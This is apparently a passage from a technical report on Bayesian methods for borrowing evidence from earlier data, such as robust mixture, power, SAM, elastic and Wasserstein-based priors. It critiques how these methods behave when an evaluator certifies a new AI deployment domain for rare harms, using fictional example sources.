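Dennis Lindley described this effect in 1957, and later pointed out that Harold Jeffreys had already set out the facts in 1939. The usual setting compares a precise hypothesis, such as "the effect is exactly zero", with a vague one. *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox* (2013) gives Lindley's original version, in which the sample grows while the p-value stays fixed. The evidence ratio then moves without limit towards the precise hypothesis, even if the p-value counts against it. *On the Mathematics of the Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox* (Villa and Walker, 2015) describes a second version, in which the posterior probability of the precise hypothesis tends to one as the prior uncertainty under the alternative grows.

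*The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (2013) notes that spreading the precise hypothesis over a small interval, instead of placing it at a single point, makes no material difference. A narrow source-based prior can therefore serve as the precise hypothesis.

Ratta, Saint-Hilary and colleagues (2026), in *On the interplay between prior weight and variance of the robustification component*, worked out what this means for robust mixtures. Suppose both components are normal distributions and the alternative is very wide. Then

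updated odds on the source = starting odds × R × exp(−d²/(2v²)).

Here d is the distance between the new result and the source's average, v is the standard deviation of the results that S predicts, and R is how many times wider the alternative's predictions are. (The paper's formulas divide by R, but its worked values multiply by it, as the formula here does.) The exponential term shrinks as the new result moves away from the source's average. But doubling R doubles the odds in favor of the source regardless of the result, so a wide enough alternative can offset any amount of disagreement between the source and the new result.

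Under the same formula, halving the starting odds whenever R doubles solves the problem. Ratta and colleagues conclude that the evaluator has to choose the weight and the spread together. The meaning of a 50% starting weight depends on how wide the alternative is.

They tested this on a simulated trial with 150 treated patients, 50 controls and earlier data equivalent to 100 controls. One design gave the earlier data a weight of 50% and used an alternative as informative as one patient. Another gave the earlier data a weight of 11% and used an alternative as informative as a sixty-fourth of a patient. When the earlier data matched, both designs raised the chance of detecting a real effect from 60% to 80%. When the data conflicted within a plausible range, both could wrongly declare an effect up to about 17% of the time, against a target of 5%. The designs differed only under an unrealistically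 large conflict of 50 standard deviations, where the first wrongly declared an effect 99% of the time and the second 6%.

So choosing the two settings together fixes the paradox, but borrowing still involves a trade-off. Weru and colleagues found a similar one in a smaller simulated trial, with 20 patients in each group and 15 earlier controls. If the old and new controls differed by at most a tenth of a standard deviation, the false positive rate stayed below the 2.5% target and power rose by up to 9.8%, compared with a test that had the same error rate but no borrowing. If they could differ by up to half a standard deviation, the false positive rate reached 5.2% and power rose by at most 0.8%.

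### Which remedies work near zero

The usual remedy is a unit-information prior, which contains as much information as a single observation. This works well for outcomes such as blood pressure, where one patient gives a rough idea of the average, but one prompt provides almost no information about a harm rate of 0.1%. On the log-odds scale, a unit-information prior at that rate has a standard deviation of about 32, compared with an estimated spread of 1.17 among the five fictional sources.

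The component added to allow for a riskier domain, written as a beta distribution centered on source C's rate, is Beta(0.001, 0.999). It fails both after harms and after a clean run. After three harms, the source has 97% of the weight. After a clean run, the upper bound is 0.17%, lower than the 0.23% from using S alone. The added component lowers the bound because, like the prior in the contrast-agent example, it favors rates close to zero.

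The table compares this prior with other choices of A, including two in which the evaluator also changes the starting weight.

| Alternative | Its average rate | Starting source weight | Source weight after 0 of 300 | Source weight after 3 of 300 | Upper bound after 0 of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(0.001, 0.999) | 0.1% | 50% | 44% | 97% | 0.17% |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 50% | 50% | 96% | 48% | 0.24% |
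| Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 50% | 99.6% | 74% | 0.23% |
| Beta(1, 9) | 10% | 50% | 96% | 26% | 0.26% |
| Beta(1, 99) | 1% | 50% | 76% | 8% | 0.41% |
| Beta(1, 299) | 0.33% | 50% | 61% | 13% | 0.36% |
| Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 1.8% | 81% | 5% | 0.45% |
| Beta(0.01, 0.01) | 50% | 0.5% | 0.8% | 3% | 0.0025% |

The row with a starting weight of 1.8% uses joint calibration. Ratta and colleagues suggest asking experts what result would leave them evenly split on whether the old data are relevant, then solving for the starting weight that gives an even split at that result. If the evaluator's answer is one harm in 300, the starting weight on the old data must be 1.8% when the alternative is uniform. The mixture then behaves much like one with Beta(1, 99) as the alternative and a starting weight of 50%. The drawback is that readers can mistake the 1.8% for deep distrust of the sources, when it mostly compensates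 for the uniform alternative's poor predictions.

The last row shows a case where joint calibration fails. For yes-or-no outcomes, Ratta and colleagues recommend a Beta(ε, ε) alternative with a tiny ε and a starting weight that shrinks with ε. Their mathematical result covers only counts strictly between zero and the number of tests, and their simulations used true rates from 10% to 90%. With an ε of 0.01, the alternative puts about half its probability very close to zero and half very close to 100%. Running 300 tests with no harmful outcomes eliminates the upper half, which leaves near-certainty that the model is harmless and an upper bound of 1 in 40,000.

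Keeping the starting weight at 50% doesn't solve the problem. After three harms, the source's weight is 85% with Beta(0.01, 0.01) and 98% with Beta(0.001, 0.001), which is Lindley's paradox again.

Empirical Bayes weights are the third remedy. *A Hybrid Prior Bayesian Method for Combining Domestic Real-World Data* describes a version that the 2025 paper calls the empirical Bayes robust MAP prior. This version sets the weight with a step function of Box's prior predictive p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as surprising as the one observed if the prior were right. Under the evaluator's S, three or more harms have a probability of only about 1.2%, so a method of this kind could drop the source if they occurred. But no harms is the most probable result under S, so its p-value is 100% and the method would borrow as much as it can. A test for conflict therefore can't protect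 the evaluator after a clean run, which is when the evaluator most needs protection.

Such weights can also miss conflicts when there are plenty of events. Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *WOW*, give an example in which 46.6% of treated patients and 43.5% of current controls respond, a difference that isn't statistically significant (p = 0.105). Earlier controls had a response rate of 40%. Borrowing from them with either empirical Bayes weights or a fixed weight of 40% lowered the estimate for the control group enough to make the treatment look significantly better.

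For harm rates near zero, the best of these choices is a realistic alternative such as Beta(1, 99). Its first parameter is 1, so it doesn't concentrate probability at zero, and its average is 1%, a rate that would worry the evaluator. It gives the new domain a 74% chance of exceeding the threshold, so it represents a real possibility of failure. The average's order of magnitude matters more than its exact value. After a clean run, the new domain fails if the alternative's average is 0.33% or 1%, but passes if it is 10%.

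The alternative component shouldn't carry too much information, either. In *Alternative prior specifications and extension to hybrid-controlled trials in Bayesian designs*, Murasaki, Ohigashi and colleagues (2026) examined an earlier design whose second component carried as much information as the external data. They found that a weaker component reduced bias when the old and new results conflicted. Suppose the evaluator used Beta(10, 990), which also has an average of 1% but is worth 1,000 prompts. If 15 of the 300 new prompts then produced harm, a rate of 5%, that component would give an estimate of 1.9%, while Beta(1, 99) would give 4%.

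### Abrupt switching

A robust mixture tends to switch rather suddenly from using the sources to ignoring them. With the uniform alternative, the sources' weight falls from 93% with two observed harms to 39% with four. Holzhauer and Weber show the same behavior with rare heart attacks, strokes and similar events in diabetes trials. Their earlier data came from 64 control groups, 25 of which had no events. They caution that robust MAP priors may behave badly when it is unclear whether the earlier and new data conflict, and that the mixture weights have no simple interpretation.

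They prefer to let the new rate shift from the forecast by an unknown amount, which follows a double-exponential distribution with a sharp peak at zero and long tails. With their settings, the shift changes the rate by less than a factor of 4.5 with 95% probability. In simulations of event rates, this approach outperformed the robust MAP prior under moderate conflict.

Adding the same shift to the five-source forecast, with μ and σ fixed, would help the evaluator little after a clean run, because it raises the chance of exceeding the threshold from 5.6% to only about 6%. The shift allows for lower rates as readily as higher ones, and a clean run favors the lower ones. To guard against a riskier domain, the evaluator has to place extra probability on higher rates specifically, as Beta(1, 99) does.

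### Choosing the starting weight

The starting weight is meant to reflect the evaluator's belief that the sources are relevant, but trial designers often choose it to keep error rates acceptable, according to *Multivariate Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing for Repeated Measures Data*. Bennett and colleagues describe choosing it at the design stage to cap the highest false positive rate over all possible true rates. Many trials give no reason for their choice. In the review of mid-stage trials by Weru and colleagues, only four of the 12 trials that discounted old data by a fixed amount explained how they chose the discount. Two used simulated error rates and two asked experts, including an HIV trial in children that consulted 13 pediatricians.

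Putting a distribution on w still requires choosing a weight, because the mixture is linear in w and averaging over the distribution leaves only its mean. Zhou and colleagues prove that a uniform prior on w has exactly the same effect as fixing w at 50%.

A tipping-point analysis makes the starting weight easier to judge. The evaluator calculates the smallest weight that would change the conclusion, then asks whether that much trust is reasonable. With Beta(1, 99) as the alternative and a clean run of 300, certifying the new domain would require a starting weight of at least about 73% on source C. Someone who thinks computer use is very different from the activity in source C should not give source C that much weight.

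The weight could also depend on how similar the domains are. The closest precedent for borrowing across kinds of harm comes from drug safety. In *Semantic Similarity-Informed Bayesian Borrowing for Quantitative Signal Detection of Adverse Events*, Haguinet, Painter and colleagues (2025) looked for side effects of 69 drugs in reports to the US Food and Drug Administration. For each possible side effect of a drug, they built a robust MAP prior from reports of medically similar side effects of the same drug. They gave more similar effects more influence, and set the weight on the whole source-based component based on how similar the closest effect was. They point out that a fixed weight would treat a set of vaguely related effects the same as a set containing a near-synonym.

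Haguinet and colleagues' method detected 57% of the side effects that the drugs' labels later listed, compared with 50% without borrowing, and detected them five months earlier on average. It also raised more false alarms, at a rate of about 32% compared with 25%, so its overall accuracy was no better. In drug surveillance, a false alarm takes up reviewers' time. An AI evaluator who borrows evidence to certify a domain instead risks missing a real harm. The evaluator would also need a way to measure similarity between domains. Haguinet and colleagues could calculate the similarity between side effects from a standard medical dictionary that arranges them in a hierarchy.

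## Setting the weight from the measured discrepancy

In a robust mixture, the evaluator chooses the starting weight before testing. Other methods calculate the weight from the measured difference between the source results and the new results. Much of the research on borrowing takes this approach. *Statistical methods for extrapolation from one population to another* counts 218 methods, of which 164 are Bayesian and adjust the borrowing to the observed agreement.

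This measurement is imprecise for rare harms. Seeing no harms in 300 prompts is only weak evidence about whether the new domain matches source C or is three times as risky. The examples below borrow only from source C, which had 10 harms in 10,000 prompts, until we discuss using several sources.

### The power prior

A power prior raises the source likelihood to a power a between 0 and 1:

prior(p) ∝ L(p; source)^a × initial prior(p).

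With a uniform initial prior, source C gives Beta(1 + 10a, 1 + 9,990a). The power a is therefore how much each source prompt counts relative to a new prompt, as in the earlier example of partial pooling.

| Power | Probability of 0 harms in 300 | Probability of 3 harms | Upper bound after 0 | Upper bound after 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.99% | 2.6% |
| 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.79% | 2.0% |
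| 0.1 | 0.59 | 0.03 | 0.36% | 0.70% |
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.005 | 0.16% | 0.20% |

After a clean run, the new domain passes the 0.3% threshold if the power is at least about 0.16. The evaluator needs a reason for choosing a value above or below that.

One reason could come from the between-domain standard deviation, σ. Chen and Ibrahim (2006), in *The relationship between the power prior and hierarchical models*, connect the two approaches mathematically and derive a guide value for the power. In the simplest case, with normally distributed estimates, the evaluator can find such a value by matching variances. A power prior inflates the source's sampling variance from s₀² to s₀²/a, while a forecast from one source has variance s₀² + 2σ². Setting these equal gives

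a = s₀² / (s₀² + 2σ²).

For source C, s₀² is 0.1. With the σ of 1.17 estimated from the five fictional sources, the power is 0.035, and the upper bound after a clean run is 0.56%. A fixed power is risky with large sources. More source prompts reduce s₀², so the power given by the formula should fall, but an evaluator who keeps the power fixed borrows more with every prompt added.

### Estimating the power from the data

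The evaluator can also give the power, a, its own prior and let the results update it. Ye, Han and colleagues explain in *Normalized Power Prior Bayesian Analysis* that simply multiplying the power prior by a prior on a fails, because the answer then depends on constants in the source likelihood that should not affect it.

Source C shows how serious the problem is. The probability of its 10 harms and 9,990 harmless responses occurring in one particular order is at most about 5 × 10⁻³⁵, while the probability of 10 harms in any order is at most about 0.13. Either is a valid likelihood for these data. But raising the first to a power close to 1 gives a tiny number, so the calculation pushes the power towards zero whatever the new tests show, which doesn't happen with the second.

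The normalized power prior removes the problem by rescaling the prior for p at each value of a, so that it always adds up to 1. The updated distribution for the power is then

p(a | all results) ∝ p(a) × probability of the new results at power a.

The table gives those probabilities. A clean run is most probable at a power of 1, where it is over 200 times as probable as at a power of 0. That ratio mostly reflects how poorly a uniform prior predicts a rare event, as in a robust mixture with a uniform alternative, so it is weaker evidence for borrowing than it seems. The probability hardly changes between powers of 0.1 and 1, which make up most of the range.

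If every power is equally likely beforehand, a clean run raises the average power only from 0.50 to 0.53. That is still more than enough for certification, because half of source C is 5,000 prompts. Using 0.53 as a fixed power gives an upper bound of 0.20% on the harm rate. Three harms lower the average power to 0.26 and give a bound of 0.39%, well below the observed rate of 1%. An evaluator who instead used the single best-fitting power would pool completely after a clean run and set the power to about 0.012 after three harms.

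Bennett and colleagues found the same sluggishness with 100 earlier and 100 current patients. Even when the two response rates were identical, the average power stayed close to 0.5. Jiang, Nie and Yuan (2020), in *Elastic Priors to Dynamically Borrow Information from Historical Data in Clinical Trials*, explain that each study counts as only one observation of how alike studies are, so adding patients to a study adds little information about that similarity. The same difficulty arises in estimating a commensurate prior's precision from one pair of domains.

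### The equivalence-probability weight

Bennett and colleagues wanted a weight that doctors could discuss without knowing how a prior on the power behaves. Their equivalence-probability weight is the probability that the new rate is within a chosen distance, δ, of the source rate. The simpler version treats the observed source rate p₀ as exact:

w = Φ((p₀ + δ − p̂)/s) − Φ((p₀ − δ − p̂)/s), with s² = p̂(1 − p̂)/n.

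Here p̂ is the observed rate in n new tests and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The evaluator uses w as the power in a power prior. A second version adds the source's sampling variance to s².

Suppose the evaluator decides that a difference of δ = 0.2 percentage points matters. After three harms in 300 prompts, the weight is 0.08 and the upper bound is 0.78%, which seems reasonable. After a run with no harms, p̂ and s are both zero, so the formula treats the new rate as exactly zero. That is within 0.2 points of 0.1%, so the weight is 1. A single clean prompt would also give a weight of 1, and the evaluator could then certify the domain with an upper bound of 0.17%. If δ were 0.05 points, the weight would be 0 after any number of clean prompts.

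Bennett and colleagues propose another weight, which measures how much the distributions for the two rates overlap in their tails and doesn't require choosing δ. After a clean run, their formula gives the new rate a beta distribution whose first parameter is zero, so all its probability is at zero, below any rate the source allows. This weight is therefore 0 in a case where the equivalence weight is 1.

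Both failures come from estimating uncertainty as if no observed harm meant no possible harm. Replacing the normal approximation with the Beta posterior, which is Beta(1, 301) after 300 clean prompts, gives an equivalence weight of 0.60 after 300 clean prompts and 0.006 after one. The size of the source is still a problem, because a weight of 0.60 counts source C as 6,000 prompts and gives a bound of 0.19%. Bennett and colleagues suggest discounting further when the old data set is much larger than the new one. If source C were capped at 300 prompts before weighting, the bound would be 0.69%.

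### The self-adapting mixture prior

A self-adapting mixture (SAM) prior has the same form as a robust mixture, but calculates the starting weight from the new results. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *SAM*, introduced it for clinical trials. It compares how probable the results are at the source's rate θ₀ with how probable they are at rates a relevant difference away:

R = P(new results | θ₀) / max{P(new results | θ₀ + δ), P(new results | θ₀ − δ)}

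w = R / (1 + R).

If the results are equally probable under both, the weight is one half.

Take a relevant difference of 0.2 percentage points again. The higher alternative to source C's 0.1% is 0.3%. The lower one would be −0.1%, which is impossible, so the evaluator might drop it. After a clean run,

R = (0.999/0.997)³⁰⁰ = 1.82, so w = 0.65.

After three harms,

R = (0.001/0.003)³ × (0.999/0.997)²⁹⁷ = 0.067, so w = 0.06.

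The weight therefore changes sharply after three harms, but after a clean run it depends on how the evaluator handles the impossible rate of −0.1%. Replacing that rate with zero makes a clean run certain under the lower alternative, and the weight falls to 0.43. This choice doesn't affect the weight after three harms, because a rate of zero can't produce any.

A larger δ makes the problem worse by raising the weight after a clean run. With the lower alternative dropped, that weight is always above one half, because a run with no harm is more probable at a rate of 0.1% than at any higher rate. If the evaluator regarded only a difference of a full percentage point as relevant, the weight would be 0.95. Yang, Zhao and colleagues are therefore too generous in calling the method calibration-free, since the evaluator still chooses the difference that determines the weight.

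The mixture then updates the weight a second time. With Beta(1, 999) as the source component and a uniform alternative, a clean run raises the weight from 0.65 to 0.998, and the upper bound is 0.23%. With Beta(1, 99) as the alternative, the weight rises to only 0.85 and the bound is 0.34%, which narrowly fails. SAM therefore still requires a realistic alternative. *SAMprior for Binary Endpoints* (Yang and Yuan, 2026), a guide to the software, uses the uniform prior.

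Their guide also compares SAM with a fixed weight of 50% in simulated arthritis trials. About 36% of the earlier control patients had responded. When 60% of the current controls and 61% of the treated patients responded, the treatment was declared better in 10% of trials with SAM, 16% with the fixed weight, and 6.5% without borrowing. SAM helps when the conflict is large and the outcome is common.

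### Using the same results twice

SAM uses the new results to set the prior and again to update it. *Frequentist-calibrated Bayesian group sequential design with dynamic borrowing* (2026) acknowledges that critics may object to this double use, and proposes testing in stages and setting each stage's prior by how closely the new data from earlier stages match the old data. If the fictional evaluator set the SAM weight after the first 150 clean prompts, it would be 0.57 instead of 0.65. The evaluator could also publish the prior before running the other 150 prompts. But splitting the tests doesn't make a clean run any better at distinguishing 0.1% from 0.3%.

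A limit on total borrowing gives more direct protection. *A Bayesian Hybrid Design with Borrowing from Historical Study* (2024) compared SAM with power priors that had such a limit. SAM was better at detecting effective treatments when the old and new controls matched, but distorted the estimates more when they didn't. *Standardized Dynamic Borrowing* (2026) points out that a mixture's starting weight doesn't directly show how much is borrowed. Its method makes the posterior an explicit mixture of estimates with and without borrowing, and caps the borrowing.

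The fictional evaluator could apply that idea by capping the source's share of the final mixture at one half. After a clean run, the posterior would be an equal mixture of Beta(1, 1299) and Beta(1, 301), with an upper bound of 0.76%. To pass, the evaluator would need a cap of at least 92%, which would be hard to defend for an untested kind of task.

### Elastic priors

Instead of mixing two priors, Jiang and colleagues widen the source-based prior as the discrepancy grows. For yes-or-no outcomes, they first combine the source data with a weak Beta(0.1, 0.1) prior, then multiply both parameters by a factor g:

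prior = Beta((0.1 + 10)g, (0.1 + 9,990)g).

The mean stays the same, and g times 10,000 is the number of source prompts borrowed. To set g, they calculate a chi-square statistic, T, which grows as the two observed rates move apart. They then use a curve such as

g(T) = 1 / (1 + exp(c + k log T)).

The evaluator chooses c and k by simulating new results. The weight g should be close to 1 for discrepancies typical of results simulated at the source's rate, and close to 0 for discrepancies typical of results simulated at rates that differ from it by δ. Jiang and colleagues find that a step function, which borrows everything when the discrepancy is below a cutoff and nothing when it is above, performs about as well and is simpler to set up.

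In the example, T is 0.30 after no harms, 1.5 after one, 8.0 after two and 18.7 after three. A clean run gives the smallest discrepancy that 300 prompts can produce, so any step function that ever borrows will borrow everything after a clean run, as the empirical Bayes weights for robust mixtures do. No choice of cutoff can fix this. Jiang and colleagues make the more general point that, with finite data, borrowing from a source that differs always raises the rate of one kind of error or the other.

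Discounting the source should raise the upper bound, but a very small g lowers it. After a clean run, full borrowing gives an upper bound of 0.15%. Reducing g to 0.1 raises the bound to 0.23%, but reducing it to 0.01 lowers the bound to 0.15% again, and at 0.001 it is about 0.001%. This happens because the formula also shrinks the first beta parameter, which concentrates probability near zero, as in the contrast-agent example. An evaluator who discarded nearly all of the source would therefore be almost certain that the new domain was harmless. A power prior avoids this by keeping a separate uniform prior and discounting only the source counts.

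### Distance between distributions

*Borrowing of information across patient subgroups in a basket trial*, by Zheng and Wason, compares the whole posterior distributions for two groups. Each posterior uses only that group's results and the same vague prior. Their measure is the Hellinger distance,

d = √(1 − ∫ √(f(p) g(p)) dp),

where f and g are the two posterior densities. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. Zheng and Wason use d as the probability of the slab in a commensurate prior, so a larger distance means weaker borrowing.

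With uniform priors, the distance between source C and the new domain is 0.98 before any new tests, 0.64 after a clean run and 0.97 after three harms. The evaluator would therefore assign a 36% probability to the two domains being practically identical after a clean run, and 3% after three harms. The distance stays high after a clean run because the new posterior is much wider than source C's. This is useful in a safety evaluation because it limits the trust gained from a handful of clean prompts. The method still needs a slab suited to rare harms.

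For several sources, the method combines the source-based predictions using shares proportional to exp(−d/s₀), where the analyst chooses s₀ (here not the sampling error used above). A smaller s₀ puts more of the weight on the closest source. In a simulated trial with six patient groups, two of which got no benefit, the treatment was approved for at least one of those two in 1.7% of runs with this method, 2.1% with a hierarchical model and 0.85% with no borrowing.

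### Choosing which sources to trust

After a clean run, measuring each source's agreement separately can favor the safest sources, as separate commensurate priors do. With a relevant difference of 0.2 points, the SAM weight is 0.65 for sources A, B and C but 0.35 for D and E. The Hellinger shares are more balanced. With Zheng and Wason's s₀ of 0.15, D gets the largest share, 27%, while A and E get 14% and 15%. *Statistical methods for extrapolation* warns that unusual results in the new population can shift weight towards sources that look similar by chance.

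In a multisource exchangeability model, each possible set of sources represents the hypothesis that its members share one rate with the new domain, while every other source has its own rate. Five sources give 32 sets, including the empty one. The evaluator calculates how probable all the results are under each hypothesis, updates the hypotheses' weights, and averages the estimates using those weights.

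With equal starting weights and uniform priors on the rates, a clean run puts 56% of the weight on the set of A, B and C and 41% on the set of A, B, C and D. All the sets containing source E together get less than 0.001%. The upper bound is 0.12%, lower than the 0.21% from complete pooling, because almost no weight goes to E, the only source that would fail the threshold.

This isn't good evidence about the new domain, because a set containing sources A, B and C gets credit for their fairly similar rates, and that similarity has nothing to do with computer use. Zheng and Wason describe a more complete approach, which averages over every way of grouping the domains, and another that considers pairs and takes less computation. Six domains can be grouped in 203 ways, and a single grouping can put A, B and C together and the new domain with E. With equal starting weights on all 203, a clean run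 leaves about a 17% chance that the new domain's rate exceeds 0.3%, so the domain clearly fails. Only the list of hypotheses has changed, since the data and the priors on the rates are the same as before.

Ohigashi, Maruo and colleagues (2024), in *Nonparametric Bayesian approach for dynamic borrowing of historical control data*, also sort studies into groups, without fixing the number of groups in advance. With MAP priors, a few unusual sources increase the estimated spread and so reduce borrowing from all the others, and their method is meant to address this weakness. It outperformed existing methods in simulations where some of eight earlier trials had a response rate of 20% and the rest 50%. It also gives the probability that each source belongs to the same group as the new data. In the calculation with 203 groupings, that probability is 58% for source A and 17% for source E, which readers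 can compare with their own view of the domains.

*Adaptively Combining Randomized and External Control Data Using a Mixture Prior* (2026) extends SAM to control patients who fall into several clusters. An evaluator could try something similar with prompt types, for instance by borrowing separately for routine and adversarial requests.

The latent exchangeability prior weights old observations individually. It assumes, as Chen and colleagues explain, that the old data come from several hidden groups, only one of which shares the new data's parameters. The analyst chooses the number of groups and a prior for their sizes. In principle, an evaluator could borrow the 2,000 medical prompts that resemble computer tasks and leave out the other 8,000.

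With only one harmful or harmless response per prompt and no other details, the model can't distinguish between source C being one group with a rate of 0.1% and being a mixture of safer and riskier groups with the same average. If a run in the new domain produced no harms, the model could assign the 10 harms to a group that the new domain doesn't share. The evaluator would have to record details of each prompt, such as its length, its topic and whether it involves tools, and those details would have to help predict harm.

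### Two methods from 2026

Kimura and Tamano (2026), in *Error-Controlled Borrowing from External Data Using Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets*, ask the analyst to state how much the old and new populations could differ, and then correct for the worst case. Their method, BOND, measures this difference with the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average change needed to turn one distribution into the other. For yes-or-no outcomes with no other information, this distance equals the difference between the two rates. If that difference is at most ρ and the old data have weight w in the estimate, borrowing can bias the estimate by at most wρ. BOND subtracts the largest possible bias toward a false positive and chooses the amount of borrowing that maximizes the worst-case chance of detecting a real effect.

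The simulations compared BOND with other methods in trials with 200 current and 500 earlier patients, a continuous outcome and a target false positive rate of 2.5%. They increased the mismatch between the current and earlier data in steps and recorded each method's worst result. The table shows three of the measures: the chance of detecting a real effect when the data match, the false positive rate when the earlier patients differ in ways that change the treatment's effect, and the chance of detecting an effect when only the earlier controls differ.

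| Method | Detection, matching data | False positives, different patients | Detection, different controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| No borrowing | 40% | 2.7% | 40% |
| Complete pooling | 89% | 100% | 0% |
| Power prior, power 0.5 | 77% | 98% | 0% |
| Commensurate prior, τ = 1 | 41% | 4.2% | 35% |
| Robust MAP prior | 74% | 8.1% | 3% |
| BOND | 77% | 2.7% | 40% |

BOND did best overall in this comparison. Kimura and Tamano write that the robust MAP prior also kept strict control of false positives, but its false positive rate was 8.1%, more than three times the target. They tested mismatches from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1, and BOND stopped borrowing once the mismatch passed about 0.1. Only a few of the tested mismatches were therefore small enough to be hard to detect.

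The amount of borrowing depended heavily on ρ in Kimura and Tamano's real example. In two trials of colorectal cancer treatments, tumors responded in 12.8% of the current controls and 36.7% of the earlier ones. With ρ set to zero, BOND borrowed the equivalent of 294 earlier patients and cut the estimated benefit from 15.6 to 6.5 percentage points. With ρ set to 0.05, it borrowed the equivalent of only 12. Setting ρ to zero assumes that the two groups have the same response rate, which these data plainly contradict. Kimura and Tamano nevertheless present the result at zero as a good balance because it remained significant with a narrower interval.

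For a rare harm, the correction can vanish. A rate can't be below zero, so the largest downward bias is w times the smaller of ρ and the new domain's true rate. The practical version of BOND uses the observed rate in place of the true one, so after a clean run the correction is zero. Kimura and Tamano offer a conservative alternative that always uses ρ. In a rough calculation of this alternative for the fictional evaluator, with source C fully pooled, the new domain passes if its true rate is at most 0.157 percentage points above source C's. Without any new tests, the limit would be 0.148 points. The 300 clean prompts therefore barely change the limit, and the certificate depends almost entirely on the assumed maximum difference, which is at least explicit and in units that people can argue about.

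In *Amortized Data Borrowing with Exchangeability-Aware Neural Posterior Estimation*, Huang, Lee and He (2026) train a neural network to estimate a new population's parameter from summaries of both old and new data. They train it on many simulated pairs of old and new data sets that differ in known ways. In their harder simulations, where the outcomes themselves had shifted, the network's bias was up to about five times smaller than the best conventional method's. Once trained, the network takes about 8 milliseconds per data set, roughly a thousand times faster than methods that repeat a full Bayesian calculation.

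That speed would help an evaluator test a borrowing plan on thousands of simulated evaluations. But Huang and colleagues stress that the network's answers are valid only for the kinds of mismatch in its training simulations. To build those simulations, the evaluator would have to decide how often new domains are much riskier than old ones, which is the same judgment the prior for σ requires.

The final table sets out what each method compares, what the evaluator has to choose, and what happens after 300 clean prompts.

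| Method | What it compares | Tuning constant | Behavior at zero harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalized power prior | Probability of the new results at each power | Prior on the power | Average power moves from 0.50 to 0.53; best-fitting power is 1 |
| Equivalence-probability weight | Whether the two rates are within δ | δ | Weight of 1, even after one prompt; 0.60 after 300 with a beta posterior |
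| SAM prior | Probability of the new results at the source's rate and at rates δ away | δ | Weight of 0.65, or 0.43 with a lower alternative of zero |
| Elastic prior | Observed rates, by a chi-square statistic | Curve or cutoff, set using δ | Smallest possible discrepancy, so the most borrowing |
| Hellinger distance | Posterior distributions | Spike, slab and, for several sources, s₀ | 36% on practically identical rates |
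| Multisource exchangeability | Sets of sources that might share the new rate | Starting weights on the sets | Drops source E; upper bound of 0.12% |
| Latent exchangeability | Individual source observations | Number of hidden groups and prior on their sizes | Can leave the source's harms out of the shared group |
| Wasserstein (BOND) | Worst case within a maximum difference | ρ | Practical correction is zero; the conservative one depends on ρ |
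| Neural estimation | Summaries of both data sets | Range of simulated mismatches | Depends on the clean runs in the training simulations |

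## When borrowing gives false reassurance

Borrowing is most dangerous when the sources are safe and the new domain is not. Suppose the new domain, computer use, has a true harm rate of 0.5%, and the evaluator borrows from source C, whose rate is 0.1%. A run of 300 prompts in the new domain would produce no harm 22% of the time. The evaluator would certify computer use only after such a run, which is also when most dynamic methods borrow the most.

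Borrowing does less damage when the sources are riskier than the new domain, because the evaluator would then refuse a safe domain rather than approve a dangerous one. Viele and colleagues describe the same asymmetry in clinical trials, where borrowing either lowers power or adds false positives, depending on the direction of the bias.

### What the certification rule lets through

The evaluator certifies the new domain if the chance that its harm rate exceeds 0.3% is at most 5%. A false certification is a certificate for a domain whose rate is not below 0.3%. With the Beta(1, 999) prior based on source C, a clean run of 300 gives Beta(1, 1299), and the chance of exceeding the threshold is

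0.997¹²⁹⁹ = 2.0%.

The domain passes. A single harm would give Beta(2, 1298) and a chance of 9.9%, so the domain would fail. The calculation therefore reduces to certifying a domain only if all 300 responses are harmless. A domain with a true harm rate of 0.3% passes 41% of the time.

The 2% and the 41% are both correct. The 2% is the chance that a domain with a clean run is unsafe, if Beta(1, 999) correctly describes how harm rates vary across new domains. The 41% is the chance that a domain with a harm rate of exactly 0.3% has a clean run, and it doesn't depend on any prior.

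This prior meets the certification rule before any testing, because it puts the chance of exceeding the threshold at 0.997⁹⁹⁹, or 4.97%. Beta(1, 999) is what a flat prior becomes after 998 clean prompts in the new domain, the number that certification requires without borrowing. Even counted at a tenth of their number, source C's prompts therefore supply all the evidence needed to certify, and the 300 tests can change that result only by finding harm.

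Adding a uniform component at equal weight raises the chance from 2.0% to only 2.2%, because a clean run leaves that component with almost no weight. Using a Beta(1, 99) component instead raises it to about 9%, so the domain fails. The evaluator could then keep testing until a longer clean run brought the chance below 5%. The table shows how often domains with different true rates would pass under several of the methods if the evaluator stopped at the first harm.

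| Method | Clean prompts | Passes at 0.1% | Passes at 0.3% | Passes at 0.5% | Passes at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source C mixed with a uniform prior | 76 | 93% | 80% | 68% | 47% |
| Source C alone | 300 | 74% | 41% | 22% | 5% |
| Five-source MAP forecast | 370 | 69% | 33% | 16% | 2.4% |
| Source C mixed with Beta(1, 99) | 450 | 64% | 26% | 10% | 1.1% |
| No borrowing | 998 | 37% | 5% | 0.7% | under 0.01% |

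Borrowing makes it easier for unsafe domains to pass, as well as safe ones. Even the Beta(1, 99) mixture, which handled a clean run better than the other alternatives, passes a quarter of domains with a harm rate of 0.3%.

### Why borrowing adds no power at a fixed error rate

Tightening the rule until false certifications are rare can remove the benefit of borrowing for safe domains. In clinical trials, that benefit is a gain in power, the chance of detecting a treatment that works. In *Power gains by using external information in clinical trials*, Kopp-Schneider, Calderazzo and Wiesenfarth (2019) proved that in many standard designs, strict control of false positives eliminates the entire gain.

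Their argument starts from the fact that the outside data are fixed before the new trial begins. Any borrowing method therefore amounts to a list of new results that would count as a success. For many common designs, statisticians already know which list gives the highest power at a given false positive rate. This is the uniformly most powerful test, and it uses no outside data. A borrowing method with the same false positive rate can at most match its power. This also applies to dynamic methods, because once the old results are fixed, the amount borrowed depends only on the new ones.

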